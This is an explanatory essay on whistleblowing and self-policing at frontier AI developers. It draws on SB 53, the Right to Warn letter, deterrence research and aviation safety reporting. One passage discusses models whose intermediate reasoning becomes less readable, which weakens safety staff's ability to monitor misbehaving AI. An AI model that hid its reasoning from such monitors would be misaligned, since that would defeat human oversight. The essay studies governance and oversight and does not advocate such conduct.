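# Internal reporting and whistleblowing at AI developers: self-policing and fear of punishment compared

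## What is internal reporting, and who polices whom?

An organisation can enforce its rules by having members watch one another and report problems, or by threatening to punish whoever breaks a rule. Nearly every organisation does some of both. The mix matters a good deal at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because outsiders see so little of their work. If a safety test never ran, for example, a regulator or journalist will usually find out only if an engineer or someone else close to the work speaks up.

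Speaking up in this way is whistleblowing. In 1985, the management scholars Near and Miceli defined it in *Organizational Dissidence* as the disclosure by present or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself, so she has to tell someone. A chief executive who cancels a dangerous launch is not a whistleblower, because he has the authority to stop it. Near and Miceli do count an internal auditor who reports a fraud, even though reporting is her job, because colleagues can still pressure her to keep quiet.

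At the time, scholars disagreed about who had to receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some counted only complaints made outside the organisation. Others also counted internal complaints, provided they went to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both kinds, partly because nobody had yet compared them properly and partly because a report to anyone can be threatening, since it shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it.

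Internal reporting means raising a concern with a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, some OpenAI staff took worries about weak security to the company's leaders and board even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. External reporting means going to a regulator, a legislature, an outside evaluator, the press or the public, and it can be confidential. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes how staff at leading AI companies confided in the consultancy Gladstone AI, which was writing a report for the US State Department and named neither the staff nor their employers. People often report internally first and go outside when nothing happens.

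### Breaches, dangers and three cases

Near and Miceli also distinguished whistleblowers, members who report acts beyond the organisation's legitimate authority, from other dissidents, who suggest improvements to things they merely dislike. They took their idea of legitimacy from the sociologist Max Weber: an organisation may do what its members and society accept that it may do. They concede that what counts as illegitimate therefore depends on who is judging. This hardly matters for embezzlement, but it makes the distinction hard to apply at AI developers, because people have not settled how much risk a company may take on everyone else's behalf with a new technology.

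One way around the problem is to let people report dangers as well as breaches, since a danger may not break any law or company rule. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, American law has for decades protected federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The drawback is that if every worry about danger counts, an ordinary disagreement over engineering starts to look like whistleblowing.

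Three cases show how much turns on this. In each, a frontier developer is about to release a model.

Suppose an AI developer is running late and releases a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's safety framework, its published rules on testing for dangerous capabilities and guarding against them, requires that test, so skipping it breaks a company rule. OpenAI's own framework, the Preparedness Framework, invites reports of such violations. It says "Any employee can raise concerns about potential violations of this policy" and commits the company to investigating, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It is less clear whether skipping the test breaks a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses almost the same example, a model released without the steps in the company's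 safety policy, and notes that such conduct can pose an obvious risk without violating any existing law. California has since passed SB 53, which requires certain developers to publish a framework, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. A company that ignores a framework the law made it publish is in a weaker position than one that ignores a voluntary promise.

**The false statement.** Under SB 53 those developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services. Suppose the assessment describes the biological-weapons test as complete, and the manager who signs it knows otherwise. In principle this case is easy to report, because the employee needs only the submission and the test logs, not a theory of AI risk. A California Legislature analysis, written while lawmakers were still amending the bill, listed false or misleading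 statements about the management of critical risk as a separate ground for reporting. In practice, few people see both documents. The engineers know that the test never ran and the policy staff know what the company told the state, but the two groups may seldom talk.

Suppose a developer decides to build a model that reasons for longer but writes fewer of its intermediate steps in a form people can read. Safety staff rely on those steps to catch a misbehaving model. Several AI companies were discussing models of this type in the summer of 2026, according to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密*, a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal interview, and Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected inside the company. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote in a post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he had warned for months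 that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". OpenAI dismissed both men in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The technical argument in these reports is about danger, not legality. No log will settle it, and a competent engineer could look at the same design and think it fine.

On a strict reading of Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, the engineer who objects to the design is making a suggestion, since a company clearly has the authority to choose an architecture. She may answer that no company has the authority to give up its means of catching a dangerous system. Both readings fit the definition, which is a fair reason to name danger separately rather than treat it as a kind of "illegitimate" practice.

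### Staff, company, industry

"Self-policing" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to staff, a company or a whole industry. In each case, those bound by the rules detect and correct misconduct themselves.

Staff police themselves when a tester notices that a colleague skipped the biological-weapons test and tells him to run it, or reports him if he won't. A company polices itself when its managers and compliance team look for skipped tests and hold back the release without a regulator requiring it. The checkers then answer to the same executives who want the launch to go ahead. An industry polices itself when competitors agree on a rule and hold one another to it. OpenAI has placed the design problem at this level, saying in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that keeping frontier models monitorable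 "requires an industry-wide commitment". There is a good commercial reason for that view, since a developer that gives up a more efficient design alone may lose ground to one that does not.

The levels are easy to confuse, and some promises involve more than one. In the White House accord of September 2026, for example, several companies jointly promised that each would police itself. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) accuse OpenAI of strong self-policing "of its own safety staff, but not of its own behavior". They help AI whistleblowers and are hardly neutral, but the distinction holds whether or not the charge is fair, because a company can search hard for leaks without ever checking whether it followed its own testing rules.

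Disciplining staff from above is closer to the alternative, enforcement by fear, which means securing compliance by threatening punishment for breaking a rule. A state does this when it fines a developer, and a developer does it when it dismisses an engineer. Self-policing concerns who watches for violations, while fear is one of several reasons people obey, so the two are not opposites. They often depend on each other, and the choice is how much to rely on each. A colleague's report may matter only because a manager can punish someone based on it, and a regulator with the power to impose large fines cannot impose one for a skipped test that nobody mentions.

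### Whose fear?

Fear also affects more than one person. The engineer who is tempted to skip the test may run it because he fears dismissal. If he skips it, a colleague who saw him may fear retaliation, meaning adverse treatment for reporting or for helping someone else to report. She can fear retaliation without having suffered it herself. When people stay silent because of what they saw or feared happening to others, the result is called a chilling effect. Sometimes one person has both fears. An engineer who went along with skipping the test and now regrets it cannot report it without reporting himself.

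Witnesses also have other reasons to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why staff may censor themselves when outside reviewers check whether a company follows its framework. They may all benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value, or they may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and a plain explanation of what the agreements actually forbid. It also suggests penalties for noncompliance. Those might deter rule-breakers, but they also give a witness who took part another reason to say nothing.

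Some staff stay silent for reasons that have little to do with punishment. Perrigo reported that many of those who confided in Gladstone were weighing the likelihood that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. A ban on retaliation does not restore that influence, or help someone who expects to be ignored. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put the belief that a report would change something among the two factors that mattered most to them, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. The survey is old and covers only what civil servants thought would move them, but it suggests that fear does not explain every silence.

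When judging a system of rules, it helps to separate deterrence, which prevents misconduct, from detection, which discovers it afterward, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a developer's teams skip 20 required tests a year, and colleagues report 10 of them. The company then announces that it will dismiss anyone who skips a test. Teams now skip only 14, but colleagues report just 3, because people don't want to get a friend fired and those who skip tests hide it. Skipped tests have fallen by 30%, but detection has fallen from one case in two to roughly one in five, and the company now misses 11 skipped tests instead of 10. Its own records show a drop from 10 to 3, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

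*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American aviation authorities grant limited immunity from enforcement for some safety reports, so that people will come forward without fear of punishment. The authorities give up some of their power to punish in return for hearing about more incidents.

### A right to warn

AI developers faced these questions publicly in the spring of 2024, mostly because of events at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, left and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise a present or former employer. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, and the company backed down after press attention. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team, also left, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*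 said their departures added to wider doubts about the company's safety practices.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, and the only named signatory then employed at a frontier developer was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which disclosed no specific hidden danger. The anonymous signatures are some evidence that OpenAI employees feared punishment for speaking out at the time, though thirteen people, most of them from one company, are not a representative sample.

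The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves insiders among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements allowed those insiders to complain only to the companies themselves. They asked developers to accept four principles:

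1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for present and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
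4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In the fourth, the signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but said they should stay free to go to the public until then. OpenAI could reply that it already had something similar. The Decoder reported at the time that the company had an anonymous integrity hotline and had just formed a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. But a company hotline falls short of a route to regulators and an independent body, and it is awkward to complain about Altman's decisions to a committee he sits on.

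The letter's legal point has held up best. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas no law yet regulated many of the risks that concerned them. In 2024, an employee who reported the false statement would have had a fair claim to protection, one who reported the skipped test a doubtful claim, and one who reported the design choice almost none. According to the official digest of SB 53, which CalMatters hosts, California's older rule likewise requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses "a violation of a law".

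SB 53 protects reports of activities that pose a catastrophic risk as well as reports of violations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer whose complaint is that a model's reasoning has become hard to read would struggle to meet it. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect disclosures of lesser dangers. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

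## Does fear of punishment prevent misconduct or hide it?

Laws such as SB 53 try to make people less afraid to report misconduct. Enforcement by fear is meant to deter the people who might commit it, and the usual starting point for analyzing this is an economic model of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that an offender, like anyone else, weighs what he might gain from an offence against what he might lose. Becker thought a useful theory of crime could do without special accounts of criminals' psychology or heredity, and he meant his to cover jaywalking and business collusion as well as murder. It applies just as easily to an engineer tempted to skip a safety test.

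### The expected cost of an offence

In its simplest form the model has three quantities: the gain from the offence (*g*), the probability of detection (*p*) and the penalty (*f*), with the gain and the penalty in the same units. A person offends if

*g* > *p* × *f*

With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 100, so a person obeys the rule unless they stand to gain more than that.

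Enforcement also costs money. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on the paper by Fleury (2019), explains that Becker looked for the amount of crime that minimizes society's total loss, counting both the harm from crime and the expense of fighting it. Inspectors and investigations are expensive, but announcing a heavier fine costs almost nothing. Because the expected cost is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, an authority can halve that chance, double the penalty, and leave the offender's expected cost at 100.

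An AI developer might be tempted to make the same saving. Checking every team's test logs takes skilled people away from other work, whereas an email announcing that anyone who skips a required test will lose their job takes five minutes. But the saving depends on *p* staying the same as *f* rises. That may be a fair assumption about a speed camera, but inside a company colleagues do much of the detecting, and they may be less willing to report someone they know if they expect him to be punished harshly.

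Suppose the company doubles the penalty to 2,000. If detection stays at 10%, the expected penalty rises to 200. If colleagues become reluctant to report and detection falls to 3%, the expected penalty is only 60. An engineer who would gain 80 by skipping the test would have run it under the milder penalty but now skips it. Doubling the penalty raises the expected penalty only if detection stays above 5%. More generally, a harsher penalty raises the expected penalty only if detection falls by a smaller factor than the penalty grows.

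In the earlier example of skipped safety tests, detection fell from 50% to about 21% once the company threatened dismissal. The expected penalty for skipping a test therefore rose only if dismissal is at least 2.3 times as bad for the engineer as the old penalty. That is easy to believe if the old penalty was a reprimand, but less so if it was demotion.

The 3% figure is invented, and the example makes several other assumptions. It assumes that punishment always follows detection, and that the engineer has no conscience or shame, knows the true odds and cares only about the average outcome. If he dreads ruin, a 3% chance of a 2,000 penalty will deter him more than the average of 60 implies. Most importantly, the example assumes that colleagues supply most of the detection, and that the severity of the penalty, rather than something like fear of retaliation, discourages them from reporting.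 A developer whose software automatically records whether each test ran, and alerts someone outside the team, could raise the penalty without losing much detection.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a 10% rise in the chance of detection has the same effect as a 10% rise in the penalty. Research on crime does not support this. In *Deterrence*, Nagin writes that considerable evidence supports the conventional view that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. He reads the research as showing, more specifically, that the certainty of apprehension deters and that the severity of the punishment that follows matters much less. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024), reviewing the same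 literature, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

Becker's framework allows for this, because people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher one. Offenders may also rarely think beyond whether they will get away with it. Either way, a company that accepts less detection in exchange for harsher punishment does worse than the drop from 100 to 60 suggests, because the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity.

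These findings come mostly from street crime and policing, and engineers at a frontier developer are in a different position. They have reputations and careers to protect, so discovery may hurt them whatever the formal penalty is. That would make the certainty of being caught matter even more, though this is a guess. Tyler writes that people's estimates of their risk "often, although not always" affect how frequently they break rules. Because deterrence depends on those estimates, a developer that quietly audits every test log won't deter staff until they learn about the audits.

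Evidence from business is thinner. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the remedies into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Used alone, neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy did, but the effect varied with the type of study and measure. The review favours combining remedies and compares this approach to the criminologist John Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", in which inspectors begin with persuasion and move up to sanctions if it fails.

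That is roughly what we would expect if the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, since an inspection raises the chance of discovery and a statute may not. But the result is weak, because a few dozen uneven studies could miss a real effect. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praises the review as diligent and long overdue but notes the limits of the studies available for most of its tests, even though the review's conclusion suits Braithwaite. A research database run by the evaluation body 3ie rates confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 article as low, but gives a high rating to the longer review behind it, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Schell-Busey and her co-authors also ask researchers to define "corporate crime" more consistently.

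The evidence for penalties is better in some narrower settings. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that an additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other plants took the regulator more seriously. But firms do not always hear about penalties. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms about a severe penalty in their own industry, and only 42% of respondents could identify the case.

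### Penalties that backfire

So far the worry has been that a penalty might deter less than it should. In some experiments, introducing one made behaviour worse.

The best-known experiment took place in private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when some came late, a teacher had to stay behind. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

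Late pick-ups at the six centres averaged 8.0 a week before the fine, 16.4 while it applied and 18.7 after it ended. At the other centres, they fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.25 over the same periods. So the fine roughly doubled late pick-ups, and removing it did not bring them back down to their earlier level.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had never said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they had to allow for something unpleasant, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. When the centre announced a small fine, they learned that this was probably the worst it would do. The second is that the fine changed the norm. Parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a kindness they should not exploit, but once there was a fine, they saw it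 as a service and could buy as much of it as they liked.

Parents in Haifa knew that staff would notice if they were late, so the study does not concern hidden misconduct. On the first explanation, the fine lowered the penalty parents expected from something vague and possibly serious to 10 shekels, so Becker's formula predicts the rise in lateness. Only the second explanation is a real problem for the formula, because there the fine removes a moral reason to be on time, which the formula leaves out. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

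Fines seem to have reduced lateness in one French town. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who arrived after 6.30 pm at its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. The town had designed the scheme with a group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by the cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child. Because the town introduced all these measures at once and there was no comparison group, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. Survey experiments that describe the day-care case to respondents have also found that fines reduce lateness, but respondents only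 had to say they would be on time, which is easier than leaving work early.

For an AI developer, the Haifa result is mainly a warning about small, fixed penalties for things staff already regard as wrong. If skipping a safety test costs a team 1% of its bonus, a manager under pressure to launch may well decide to accept the loss and skip it. The manager is much less likely to see dismissal as a fee for skipping the test.

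Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied how people understand a decision that carries a penalty. Participants played managers whose firms had agreed to limit pollution. Keeping the agreement was expensive, and each firm gained by breaking it. In two of the three experiments, a weak system of checks and penalties produced less cooperation than no system at all. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* (Chui and Grieder, 2019) reports that the weak system had a 5% chance of detecting a violation and the strong one 50%. In the second experiment, participants who faced sanctions were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

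Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the result in two steps. First, the sanction affects what kind of decision people think they face. Then, if they see it as a business decision, they work out whether cheating is to their advantage, and under a weak system it is. With no sanction, more people ask what they ought to do, and the odds of detection matter little to them.

Tenbrunsel wrote that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as an ethical matter behaved ethically, against about 44% of those who saw it as a business matter. The passage, which discusses the 1986 Challenger disaster and is reprinted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), does not name the experiment. If the participants chose their own way of seeing the decision, part of the gap may reflect who they were, since someone who intends to cheat has good reason to call it business. In later experiments, reported in *It's Just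 Business* (2022), Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann found that the frame itself affects whether people misrepresent facts. That supports the second step of the explanation, but it does not show that sanctions put people in a business frame.

Chui and Grieder dispute the idea that sanctions weaken ethical motives, and their experiment usefully measured reporting as well as wrongdoing. They had 384 students in Switzerland play a game for money in groups of three, with each player starting a round on 100 points. The first player could steal from the second, gaining 40 points and costing the victim 60. The victim could pay 15 points to report the theft to the third player, an observer, who could pay 5 to support the report. The observer's only evidence was a computer message, which was wrong one time in five. In three versions of the game, the observer's support led to an investigation that was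 correct 55%, 85% or 100% of the time, and a convicted thief finished on 40 points. In a fourth version, the observer's support led straight to punishment, without an investigation.

| Version of the game | Players who stole | Victims who reported | Observers who supported them | Rough risk of punishment for a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak investigation (55%) | 68.8% | 77.1% | 55.1% | 23% |
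| Strong investigation (85%) | 50.9% | 79.1% | 61.5% | 41% |
| Very strong investigation (100%) | 36.8% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 66% |
| No investigation | 52.5% | 93.5% | 70.3% | 66% |

The last column, which is not from Chui and Grieder, multiplies the rates of reporting, support and correct investigation for rounds in which the computer message correctly pointed to a theft. It helps explain the odd result that players stole more under weak investigations than under none. A thief who escaped finished with about 140 points and one who was convicted with 40, so stealing earned more points on average than not stealing if the risk of punishment was below roughly 40%. The risk was well below that under weak investigations, but punishment was fairly likely when there were no investigations, so a business frame is not needed to explain the difference.

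The arithmetic does not explain why players stole so much more with no investigation than with a very strong one, when the risk was about the same. Chui and Grieder argue that a system that reliably catches thieves also shows people that stealing is wrong and unusual. They found that players' moral judgements and sense of what was normal accounted for part of the effect on wrongdoing. Players may also have noticed a stated 100% more readily than they noticed how often observers would punish them.

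Victims' willingness to report matters as much here as thieves' fear. Victims reported most often when there was no investigation, but that version also produced the most false accusations. They reported least when a weak investigation could easily clear the thief after the victim had paid to complain. Reporting rose from 77.1% with the weak investigation to 88.6% with the very strong one, but this increase was only marginally significant.

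Anonymous students who never expect to meet again are a poor substitute for colleagues. More importantly, none of these experiments tests the worked example's key assumption that reporting falls when the penalty rises. Chui and Grieder varied how well the system detected theft but kept the penalty the same, Tenbrunsel and Messick did not measure reporting by colleagues, and in Haifa there was nothing to report. The closest evidence comes from places that took punishment away.

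### Sparing people who report errors

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, began offering leniency to people who reported safety problems. It soon concluded that people would be franker with another organization, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of what went wrong, and NASA removes the names. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against the people who wrote them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

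Immunity has strict limits, which the FAA sets out in a document called Advisory Circular 00-46. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, and the reporter escapes only the fine or suspension. Even that much depends on four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the competence to hold a licence.
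3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

A pilot who enters restricted airspace can therefore protect herself by reporting it promptly if she strayed in by mistake, but not if she did it on purpose to save time.

The effect is easier to see in Denmark, which changed its rules abruptly. Danish air traffic controllers had feared punishment and press coverage, since newspapers could obtain their reports under freedom-of-information law. In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from penalties, except in cases such as gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety network, reports at Naviair, the country's air traffic control company,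 rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after.

Nearly all of the increase must be incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, because Danish airspace did not become 65 times more dangerous in a year. It is less clear how much of the increase was due to immunity, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence. Controllers still had reason to fear punishment, but now more for hiding a mistake than for admitting it. More reports also do not necessarily mean that flying became safer, which depends on whether anyone reads them and fixes the problems they describe.

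*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, found a similar pattern in hospitals. It compared medication errors over six months in eight units with nurses' ratings of their teams and managers. Edmondson expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had higher recorded error rates.

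Her explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes, not that they made more of them. To check, a second researcher who did not know the error rates observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he found more open tended to have more recorded errors, while staff in some of the others were afraid of blame. Her explanation is persuasive, but eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each unit made. Some of the units with high rates may have had sicker patients or more complicated prescriptions.

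The finding is most useful to AI developers for interpreting their records. If one team reports 12 botched safety tests in a year and another reports none, the first team may be the more honest one. If a manager punishes it, both teams may report none the next year.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate breaches

A good objection is that pilots and nurses who make these reports are mostly confessing to mistakes, while much of the worry about AI developers concerns things people do on purpose. The FAA excludes deliberate violations from protection, and Denmark did not protect gross negligence. Nothing in the aviation record suggests that managers should escape punishment by reporting themselves if they cancel a model's biological-weapons test to meet a launch date or sign a statement they know to be false.

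Becker's model helps explain why deliberate misconduct and mistakes call for different treatment. A manager who cancels a test weighs what she gains against the punishment she risks, so increasing that risk may change her mind. An engineer who sets up a test wrongly, and discovers a month later that it measured nothing, made no such calculation. The threat of dismissal might have made him check his work more carefully, but after the mistake its main effect is to give him a reason to keep quiet. Immunity for such mistakes gives up little deterrence and may gain a good deal of information.

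Someone other than the employee usually decides whether a breach was deliberate, and does so afterwards. Suppose an engineer runs a shortened version of a test because the full one takes three weeks and she believes, reasonably or not, that the short one is good enough. Her employer may see a deliberate breach where she sees engineering judgement. If she cannot tell in advance how her employer will judge it, a severe penalty for deliberate breaches will also discourage her from admitting to what may have been an honest mistake. The FAA's conditions reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it, because someone still has to decide whether a violation was inadvertent.

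Immunity for one's own errors also does little for a witness. The colleague who saw the manager cancel the test has nothing to confess, but she fears retaliation or getting a friend fired. The engineer who knowingly went along with the cancellation has the best evidence, but he is worse off than she is because the aviation rules would not cover him. In many countries, by contrast, competition authorities spare the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward, even though price-fixing is deliberate, because they might never learn of the cartel without a confession.

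## When do members of an organisation police each other?

Leniency for people who confess gives no reason to speak up to someone who only witnessed the wrongdoing. An AI developer that wants witnesses to report a manager for cancelling a safety test, or to stop the manager from cancelling it, has to rely on other motives. In some groups those motives lead members to do most of the policing themselves, but in others they lead members to protect the offender.

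### What a colleague can do that an inspector can't

Suppose an engineer runs a two-day version of a three-week test and records the full test as complete. A colleague notices within days because the results came back far too soon. She also understands what the short version is likely to miss, whereas an inspector might read the log months later and see nothing wrong. She can object before the launch, while fixing the problem still takes only three weeks. She can start by asking an awkward question in a meeting or refusing to put her name to the results. If the engineer is a friend, she may be willing to tell him to run the test again even if she would never get him dismissed.

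But the closeness that lets her see the problem also gives her reasons to ignore it. She may like him. He may review her work or have a say in her promotion. If nobody else understands the evaluation software, she will need his help again. If they both own shares in the company, they gain when the model ships on time.

Extra witnesses don't necessarily help, because each can leave the job to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Say that *N* people see a breach, that a report by anyone is worth *b* to each of them, and that whoever makes it pays a personal cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If each witness stays silent with probability *q*, she is indifferent between reporting and waiting when

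*c* = *b* × *q*ᴺ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the value of a report multiplied by the chance that nobody else makes one. Suppose a witness loses half as much by reporting as the report is worth. With two witnesses, each stays silent half the time, and there is a 25% chance that nobody reports. With ten, each stays silent about 93% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to about 46%. The model assumes that witnesses are alike and never discuss what they saw. Real colleagues can agree to complain together, and an employer can make one named person responsible for raising problems.

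### Keeping rules when nobody is looking

An organisation needs less policing if its staff follow the rules unprompted. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) compares two ways of getting employees to follow rules. Under "command-and-control", they obey because of what they expect to gain or lose. Under self-regulation, they obey because they think they should. Tyler examines two beliefs that might lead them to think so: that the company is entitled to have its rules obeyed (legitimacy), and that its values match their own. Self-regulation is narrower than self-policing because it covers people restraining themselves but not people watching others.

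Tyler and his fellow psychologist Steven Blader tested the comparison in two studies published in 2005, which they describe in an article for NYU's Stern business school, where Blader taught. In the first, 540 employees of a multinational bank rated, in confidential questionnaires, how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they neglected work rules. They also answered questions about legitimacy, shared values, how closely their supervisor watched them, and how much it would hurt if they were caught breaking a rule. Legitimacy and shared values predicted their behaviour better than surveillance and sanctions did.

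The second study covered employees from many American companies and industries, and its results were more mixed. Legitimacy and shared values were again associated with all three kinds of behaviour, and they mattered more than sanctions for whether employees broke rules or followed them unobserved. But command-and-control had the larger influence on ordinary compliance. Employees who thought their supervisor would notice what they did behaved better on all three measures, while the consequences they expected had only a small effect on two of them. This fits the evidence from crime that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

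Self-reports are a reasonable way to learn what employees believe, and almost the only way to learn what they do unobserved. They are much weaker evidence that those beliefs cause the behaviour. An employee who wants to look loyal may exaggerate both his respect for the company and his obedience to it. Another who has been falsifying his expenses may decide later that the company deserved it, so that his low opinion followed the rule-breaking. To deal with false reporting, Blader and Tyler obtained supervisors' ratings for many people in the second study, but supervisors can't rate behaviour they didn't see.

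One sample statement used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Someone who agrees with it will almost certainly report following the supervisor's policies, so part of the correlation may come from the wording. The belief is also a problem for safety, because an engineer who holds it will run every required test unless a manager tells him to cancel one. Tyler excludes this case by assuming that a company's leaders want staff to follow the rules.

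Neither study, as described, examined whether employees would confront or report a colleague. The results are a good reason to make rules that staff respect, since fewer people will then break them, but they don't show how colleagues will respond when someone breaks one.

### Farmers, fines and agreements

Better evidence about people who watch one another comes from farmers, fishers and herders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources such as irrigation canals and fishing grounds, where whatever one person takes leaves less for everyone else. She found many communities that had managed such a resource for generations under their own rules. Others ruined theirs, as was commonly predicted of users without a government to stop them. *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2009) returns to the features that the durable systems shared, two of which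 concern policing. The people who monitor are users themselves or answer to the users, and sanctions are graduated, so that a first offence brings a light penalty and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.

On some canals, farmers take turns to open their gates. The farmer whose turn is next waits nearby and can see whether the one before him closes his gate on time. Watching takes almost no effort, and he has good reason to do it because any extra minute reduces his own water. The fine for a first offence may be trivial, but the offender learns that people noticed, and everyone else learns that they are not the only ones obeying. Fines rise for repeat offences, unlike the fine at the Haifa day-care centres, which stayed the same however often a parent came late.

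Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In 1992, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this claim experimentally in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell if the group put in too much. Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about a fifth of the maximum. A single chance to talk raised this to a little over half, although their agreements were not binding.

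When players could pay to fine one another but could not talk, the fees and fines cost the groups more than they gained, and the groups finished with less than a tenth of the maximum. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines finished with about 90% of the maximum after paying for it. Only a handful of groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, the large gap suggests that members use penalties more sensibly when they have agreed on what the penalties are for.

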